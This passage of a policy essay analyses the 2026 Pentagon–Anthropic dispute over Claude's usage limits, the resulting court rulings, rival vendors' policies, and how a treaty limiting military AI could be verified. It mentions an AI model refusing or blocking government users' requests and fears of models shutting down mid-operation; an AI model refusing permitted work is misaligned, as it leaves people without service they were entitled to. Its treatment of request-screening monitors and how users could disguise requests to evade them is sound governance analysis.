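Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it.

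In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to accept one contract term, "all lawful uses". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as War had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The courts later disagreed about whether the refusal or the publicity had provoked the government.

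The department's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

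Michael's best point was about who grants exceptions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait mid-operation for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself, but even a rarely used exception of this kind would worry a commander. A treaty could avoid the problem by letting a public authority grant exceptions.

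The department's conduct also casts doubt on how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed collaboration on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two statutes send challenges to different places. Their definitions of "supply chain risk" also differ:

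| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all wording | "Otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
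| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read the first statute as covering covert acts such as sabotage. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. By then the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Its remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but Lin noted that the department tests each version and decides when to deploy it.

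She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company due process. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary March order, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the statute requires no bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the incident Lin described, the user was a public health agency using the ordinary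 commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the department could not keep using models "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also accepted that the department could exclude Anthropic completely without examining every contractor's use of Claude, and held that notice after the exclusion was enough.

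The two courts can both be right about their own statutes, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about hers, but their explanations of why the government acted conflict. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin points out that the department had lived with the restrictions for two years, and that it acted the day after Amodei criticised its position in public. Both chronologies are accurate, but Amodei announced the refusal and criticised the department in the same statement, so timing alone cannot show which of the two prompted the government to act. Lin's conclusion has more support in what officials wrote, since Michael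 wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

Neither court held that the department had to accept Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and her order allowed it to drop Claude through ordinary procurement. Even a complete victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment but would not keep the company's two restrictions in force.

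### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent on the statute alone. The statute lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it too must refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

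Her reading seems better. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading most of them could be said to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" a function. But the broader wording of "any person" supports the majority, and its view is the law for now.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive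 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest that the September ruling may not last.

The ruling makes a treaty harder to implement. The most reliable way to carry out a prohibition is to build it into the model, but the majority counted built-in limits among the reasons Claude was a risk. An American developer that trained its model to refuse certain military requests could also be designated a supply chain risk. A statute implementing a peaceful-purposes clause should therefore state that limits the treaty requires are not such a risk.

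### The other suppliers

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by June the Maven targeting system was using xAI's model Grok.

OpenAI once had a much broader restriction than Anthropic's. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications as well as weapons development. It deleted the military ban but still forbade using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cyber defence tools it was helping a Pentagon research agency develop. OpenAI didn't need approval from any customer or government to delete the ban, because the ban was only company policy.

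In the 2026 agreement, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons wording it first published applied only where law or the department's policy already required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI also planned to run its models in the cloud with its own safeguards, which could give it some technical control that Anthropic lacked. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, but a limit that repeats existing policy adds very little.

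Google's experience shows the same thing over a longer period. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into today's targeting system, Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Other companies took over the work and Maven continued. In February 2025 Google removed these exclusions, citing global competition for leadership in AI. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law, which is close to the non-aggressive reading.

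Google's refusal kept it out of Maven for some years, but the Pentagon still got the system. A single supplier's refusal may still matter when its model is much better than the others, because the buyer would then have to use a worse one. Hegseth's praise for Claude suggests that this was partly true in February 2026. But the advantage did not persuade him to accept two restrictions, and rival developers tend to catch up.

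### Llama and the problem of downloaded weights

Anthropic could at least refuse to supply its customer with the next version. Meta gave up that control when it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. The Llama licence required users to follow an acceptable use policy that prohibited military and warfare applications, among other uses.

In June 2024 a paper by Chinese researchers, two of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, described a tool called ChatBIT. The researchers had taken a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and trained it further to answer military questions. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, with some justification, since the paper did not show that any unit had deployed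 ChatBIT.

Meta's remedies were weak. The licence allowed it to end a user's rights and demand that the user delete the model, but Meta could not check whether the user had complied. It could have sued for breach, but a military institute in Beijing had little reason to obey an American judgment. Meta was also lucky to learn of the breach, which the researchers had revealed by publishing a paper. If an army adapted the same model in secret, the developer would have no evidence of a breach.

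In November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended this permission to several allies. The prohibition on military use thus became a rule about which armies could use the model. It bound American forces, who would probably have respected a licence, until Meta exempted them, and it did little to restrain the Chinese researchers who ignored it. A peaceful-purposes clause that relied on licences for published weights would likewise mainly constrain users who were already inclined to comply.

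### If the governments of all major suppliers joined

Suppose the United States, China and every other country with a leading developer accepted a treaty with a short list of forbidden functions, and passed laws to carry it out. The largest change would be that a ministry could no longer drop a supplier for refusing a forbidden use and hire a more willing competitor, because the competitor would be under the same law. Suppliers could also refuse without fearing that a rival would take the business.

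The treaty would also change what "all lawful uses" means. If a statute made it unlawful for the armed forces to let a model select and attack targets without a human decision, a contract for all lawful uses would exclude that function. The supplier would not have to negotiate the exclusion and could not remove it later by editing its policy. For this to work, the statute must bind the defence ministry directly. A law addressed only to companies would leave the ministry free to do the same thing with a model it had trained itself.

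A treaty would also answer the objection that Trump and Hegseth raised most loudly, that a private company should not decide how the United States fights, because the president and the Senate would have made that decision. The dispute with Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence against such a treaty than it first appears. Trump reportedly agreed with Xi in November that humans should be involved in major military decisions. But Hegseth's department also wanted no limits beyond existing law, whoever set them, and it would presumably press that view on anyone negotiating a treaty.

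A treaty would still depend on the buyer's consent, because the governments that would have to ratify the clause are also the biggest military customers for frontier AI. They would consent by ratifying the treaty instead of by signing a contract. A government that later changed its mind could withdraw from the treaty, or its legislature could repeal the implementing law and leave the state in breach.

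The treaty also would not recover weights that armies have already downloaded. Governments could require developers to keep future frontier weights private or delay publishing them, but this would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on open models. Suppliers in countries outside the treaty could continue to sell without conditions. If their models were only a few months behind the best, an army might settle for them.

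The wording of the clause would matter as much as the number of states that joined. If it used only the words "peaceful purposes" and the parties read them as "non-aggressive", the clause would have supported neither of Anthropic's restrictions. That reading allows autonomous weapons in a lawful war and does not cover what a state does to its own citizens. A contract for all lawful uses would then permit the same military work after ratification as before.

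Even with precise wording, national courts might not enforce the statute firmly in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that in April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". That dispute was about procurement, and judges might take a clear statutory ban more seriously. But judges are most reluctant to overrule a defence ministry during a war, when a peaceful-purposes clause matters most.

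## Checking whether states comply

A court may hesitate to overrule its own country's defence ministry, but it can order the ministry to hand over documents. Foreign governments cannot, so they need verification, a way to check that another party is keeping an agreement. Researchers have proposed many verification methods for AI since 2023. Most would help inspectors locate a country's chips or find out whether someone is training a large model. To check compliance with a peaceful-purposes clause, inspectors would have to learn what people use a model for, which is much harder.

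### Four questions for an inspector

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre that belongs to the imagined defence ministry. They could try to answer four questions:

| Question | Example of an answer | Rule it would help to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where are the chips? | 4,000 chips in this hall | A limit on sites or on the number of chips |
| What kind of workload is running? | Answering requests, not training | A cap on training |
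| Which model is running? | The approved version, unaltered | A list of approved or banned models |
| For what purpose? | Planning flood relief | A peaceful-purposes clause |

Answering one question does little to answer the others. An inspector who has counted every chip in the building still doesn't know what the chips are doing, and confirming that they run a particular model doesn't reveal whether it is being used to plan a relief convoy or an invasion.

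*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declared and undeclared work. Inspectors have to check that a state's reports of its workloads are accurate and that those workloads are permitted. They also have to check that the state has no unreported workloads, either at a known site or at a secret one. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so verification is only about as effective as its weakest check.

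### What the proposed methods can reach

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also discuss site visits and limits on how chips connect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds methods that look at what users ask. Taken together, their assessments suggest roughly this comparison:

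| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site visits and chip counts | Location | Could start now | Where a country's computing is, and how much it has |
| Location signals from chips | Location | Needs chips that resist tampering | The rough location of each chip |
| Power and current sensors | Type of workload | Research stage | When a site is busy |
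| Limits on links between chips | Type of workload | Close to existing technology | Very little |
| Network taps | Type of workload, perhaps the model | Needs devices that both sides trust | Weights and requests, if the device leaks |
| Re-running samples of work | Type of workload and model | Needs a computing cluster that both sides trust | Weights and data, if the cluster leaks |
| Certificates signed by chips | Type of workload and model | Current chips are probably not secure enough | In principle, only "pass" or "fail" |
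| Automatic screening of requests | Purpose, in part | In use at companies, but hard to prove complete to outsiders | The content of any request that inspectors open |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All four | Available now, with unclear effectiveness | Whatever the source knows |

Finding chips is the most advanced part of verification. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Servers in several countries could also estimate a chip's location by each sending it a signal and timing the reply, which gives the chip's maximum distance from each server. But a state could fake the replies if it extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign them.

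During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer requests mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that could carry only text.

Another approach is to measure the electricity that chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings from one type of Nvidia chip, including some taken while training was hidden among declared requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that classifying workloads can be accurate in cooperative clouds, but that nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

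Inspectors could confirm which model is running by repeating random pieces of the declared work on separate chips and comparing the results. The inspected state would control what information left the room, and the inspectors would supply and guard the equipment. Alternatively, the ministry's chips could sign certificates that record which model produced which output.

Certificates would give the most detailed view, but existing chips are not secure enough to be a good basis for them. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. They calculate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

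Most of this technology is immature. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers of verification until that research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which seems sensible because nobody has yet tried these methods on an unwilling state.

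*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic in and out of a cluster. Even if this worked, the records would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and someone would still have to decide whether that activity complied with the rules.

### Why purpose is the hardest to check

Arms inspectors have sometimes identified a forbidden weapon by measuring it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors used a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that no comparable method exists for detecting harm from AI in advance.

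A request for a plan to deliver fuel to three airfields could be for an exercise or an invasion, and a forecast of spare parts is just as ambiguous. Even an inspector who read the request on a military server could not tell which it was for, because that depends on orders and intentions that aren't stored there.

What inspectors need to find out depends on the wording of the clause. If "peaceful" means non-aggressive, they would have to determine whether an operation was lawful, which they cannot do by examining a computer. If the clause excludes all use by armed forces, they only need to know who the user is. Cloud companies could check users' identities, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose, although customers report that purpose themselves. If the clause forbids a list of functions, inspectors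 can look at what the model is connected to.

Most research on verification has not dealt with military use. Baker and colleagues give one example of a limit on military AI, which they translate into a rule about training data, such as data on weapons. They add that a small model may often be enough for a narrow military task. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, gives these examples of what to verify: how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety.

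Of the technical methods, automatic screening comes closest to checking purpose. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would read each request and response and flag the forbidden ones. AI companies already do this to enforce their own use restrictions. Scher considers the method for an agreement that bans certain AI research. He thinks adding a new category would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the classifier covered every use would be very hard. Users could also disguise their requests.

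Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of that time. But a model trained this way would probably still classify a fuel plan for an invasion as harmless.

People are a better source of evidence about purpose, because some officials know what a project is for. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can reveal this without any access to the chips. Scher suggests rewarding informants and offering asylum to them and their families. The American securities regulator already rewards whistleblowers with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The main weakness is that a small military project needs few people, and its leaders can choose loyal ones.

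### Classified networks

Armed forces do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which are separate from the internet and closed to anyone without a security clearance. The uses that a strict clause would most need to stop, such as target selection and weapons design, are likely to happen there. Even Anthropic could not see what the US Department of War asked Claude, and the department would be much less willing to give a foreign inspector access.

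*Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, lists model weights, code, training data and logs among the things states might have to share for inspection. The logs alone could expose war plans, and even a count of requests could hint at them. If a targeting unit's traffic rose from 5,000 requests a day to 40,000, a rival might guess that an attack was near and move its forces.

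*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives similar warnings about data that seem innocuous. For example, a record of when chips were out of service could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store such records and learn more from them later with better AI.

In theory, a sealed device could read everything on the network and report only "pass" or "fail". But the ministry would have to allow equipment trusted by its rival into its most secret rooms. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, without strong precautions, such devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The device would also have to determine what the fuel plan was for.

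A treaty could leave out classified networks, but inspectors would then be checking only the places where a government had the least reason to break the clause. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes them. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are used, the owner must power them off, and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. That might be a reasonable demand in an agreement to prevent human extinction, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese army switching off its planning computers for a peaceful-purposes clause.

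Inspectors could also check only the number of chips on classified networks, somewhat as INFCIRC/153 lets a state report only the quantity and composition of the nuclear material it uses in submarines. This would limit the size of the exception but would not show what the chips were used for.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Other technologies have posed the same problem. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why attempts at arms control fail. They argue that two features of a technology matter:

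- *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It determines how closely inspectors have to look.
- *Integration* is how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and its economy. It determines how much else inspectors would learn while they were looking.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and found four patterns:

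| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with little or no inspection, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with close inspection, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone", where inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn too much.

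Nuclear technology avoids the dead zone because it has few uses. Inspectors need close access to enrichment plants, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but this access reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear companies, but they did not raise any risk to military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

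Talks on anti-satellite weapons went worse. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle listed as a banned weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. By 1984 the US government had decided that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about its other activities in space.

### Where frontier AI falls on the scales

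Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted to military use. Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart on almost all of these criteria. A bank and a cyber unit can use the same weights on the same chips, and Vaynman and Volpe think armed forces could convert civilian AI systems within hours. Only deployment might reveal a military use, for example if an army ran the model on a separate network.

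Frontier AI is also about as integrated as a technology can be. The Pentagon uses Grok for both recruitment and targeting, so an inspector checking one use could learn about the other. The same access might expose a company's model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

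However, their data do not quite cover AI. They left out technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as electricity and communications, and they describe AI as one such enabling technology. Only five of the cases they studied fall in the dead zone. The theory could plausibly apply to AI, but the data do not test whether it does.

Training and using frontier AI may also belong in different places on the scales. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, where a single fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large training run is reasonably visible because it needs so many chips and so much power, but using the finished model leaves far fewer traces. So the dead zone seems too pessimistic a description of training, but about right for use.

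Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that more checking need not mean more exposure, because new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. If a device reports only whether a model is on an approved list, it matters less how many things the model does. This is probably the most serious objection to the theory, but it depends on devices that are not yet secure enough. These devices also work best for questions with a technical answer, and questions about purpose usually don't have one. Daley regards it as conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from secrets in a contest with a hostile state.

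Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military AI easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, so the two governments could agree to limit them without inspections. Governments and companies could likewise run military AI on isolated networks and distinct hardware, or give it a technical watermark.

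These markers would help verify a treaty that allowed military AI but limited its amount or functions. They would do little for a clause that banned military use altogether, because a government breaking the ban would not mark evidence of its own violation.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium and eight chips

The IAEA plans its inspections to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's methods could offer AI. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual reason for the comparison, which is that chips, like plutonium, are scarce, and tracking them largely accounts for the technology's risks.

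This works fairly well for training, but running a copied model takes far fewer chips. Suppose a model's weights are one trillion numbers of one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them could run the model, with 1,128 gigabytes for the weights and some working space. By the IAEA's logic, the significant quantity would be about eight chips.

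Inspectors could not account for chips precisely enough to detect a single eight-chip server. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could track their use to within 1 per cent, 10,000 chips, enough for 1,250 such servers, could be used for forbidden work undetected. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that smaller activities could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight chips in the world.

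Compliance is also harder to check because model weights can be copied. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, a careful inventory can reveal the loss. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

The comparison overstates the danger of a single server in some ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium could destroy a city, whereas one server might support a missile design team but not the 1.2 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. An army that wanted frontier AI in every office would need many more chips, and inspectors might notice those. They would be much less likely to notice a small secret team, which could be doing the work other governments fear most.

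### How many workloads to check

Inspectors could check declared work by random sampling. Suppose a state declares a very large number of workloads and 0.1 per cent of them are forbidden. Each check then has a 99.9 per cent chance of landing on a permitted workload. The chance that 1,000 checks in a row do so is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of finding at least one forbidden workload is therefore:

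1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

With 3,000 checks, it rises to about 95 per cent. The total number of workloads hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks would be enough for a million workloads or a billion.

This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden workload they see. The number of checks needed rises if they miss some, and rises much faster if violations are rare:

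| Share of workloads that are forbidden | Share of those that inspectors recognise | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | All | About 3,000,000 |

A missile engineer who got crucial help in a few dozen requests might fall in the last row. The calculation also covers only what the state declares. If the state moves forbidden work to chips that inspectors don't know about, no number of checks on declared workloads will find it.

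### Why most alarms would be false

Inspectors could instead screen all declared sessions automatically. Suppose there are a million sessions, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
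| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. Permitted sessions outnumber forbidden ones 999 to 1, so even the monitor's fairly low error rates produce many false alarms.

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,815 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, which is affordable. The loss of secrecy would be a bigger problem, because reviewers would open almost 10,000 permitted sessions, some of which might contain trade secrets or lawful military plans. A government that had broken the clause could also dismiss an alarm by correctly pointing out that more than nine in ten were false.

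A second screen would help if its errors were different. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would flag 810 of the forbidden sessions and only about 100 of the permitted ones. But the errors would probably overlap, because if one program misclassifies a haulage company's fuel schedule as military planning, another is likely to do the same.

Governments have no formula for deciding how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement about acceptable risk rather than a scientific finding. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

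### Checks that ask for less

The drafters of an AI agreement could likewise leave out what inspectors cannot check. For example, a state could list certain data centres as civilian and promise to keep military users out of them. Inspectors would check the customer lists, who is behind each account and how the data centres connect to other networks. They would not need to enter a classified network or decide what any request was for. Baker and colleagues note that narrower claims can make parts of verification unnecessary, and in this case inspectors would not have to search the country for hidden data centres.

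This check seems fairly practical, although it would reveal a good deal about commercial customers. A civilian contractor could still pass a model's answers to an army. The state could also move civilian work to the centres, freeing its other chips for military work.

Checks on a shared laboratory could go further, because the members could design it for inspection from the start. Scher and Thiergart think a promising way to monitor a model's use is to keep its weights from leaving a data centre and watch that centre closely. Each member could keep its own staff there permanently, as the US nuclear regulator has done at American power plants since 1978. Members could also agree to let inspectors read a sample of requests to the model, which would be easier to accept if nobody sent classified questions. But the checks would not cover what members did with their own models, and they would no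 longer cover every use of the shared model if a member stole a copy of its weights.

For a clause that forbids only a few functions, inspectors could examine the equipment a model might control instead of the model itself. CSET's 2021 report *AI Verification* proposes limited software inspections to establish whether a system contains AI that could control a regulated function. For nuclear launch, inspectors would look for any path by which a model's output could reach the launch command without a human decision. They would not need to identify the model or read what officers ask it. Even this inspection would be hard to negotiate, because launch systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left.

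Other forbidden functions are harder to check in this way. An army may own thousands of drones, and a software update could remove the human decision from all of them. To check a ban on nominating targets, inspectors would again need access to the classified network to see how officers use the output.

A ban on damaging civilian infrastructure is different because the damage is visible. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments should focus on managing behaviour, which others can observe through its effects. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Investigators would also have to identify who was responsible and show that a frontier model had carried out the attack.

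If drafters chose which uses to list by what inspectors could check, they would probably begin with nuclear launch, which involves relatively few systems. Designing weapons takes few requests to a model and no special equipment, so detecting it would depend mostly on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.
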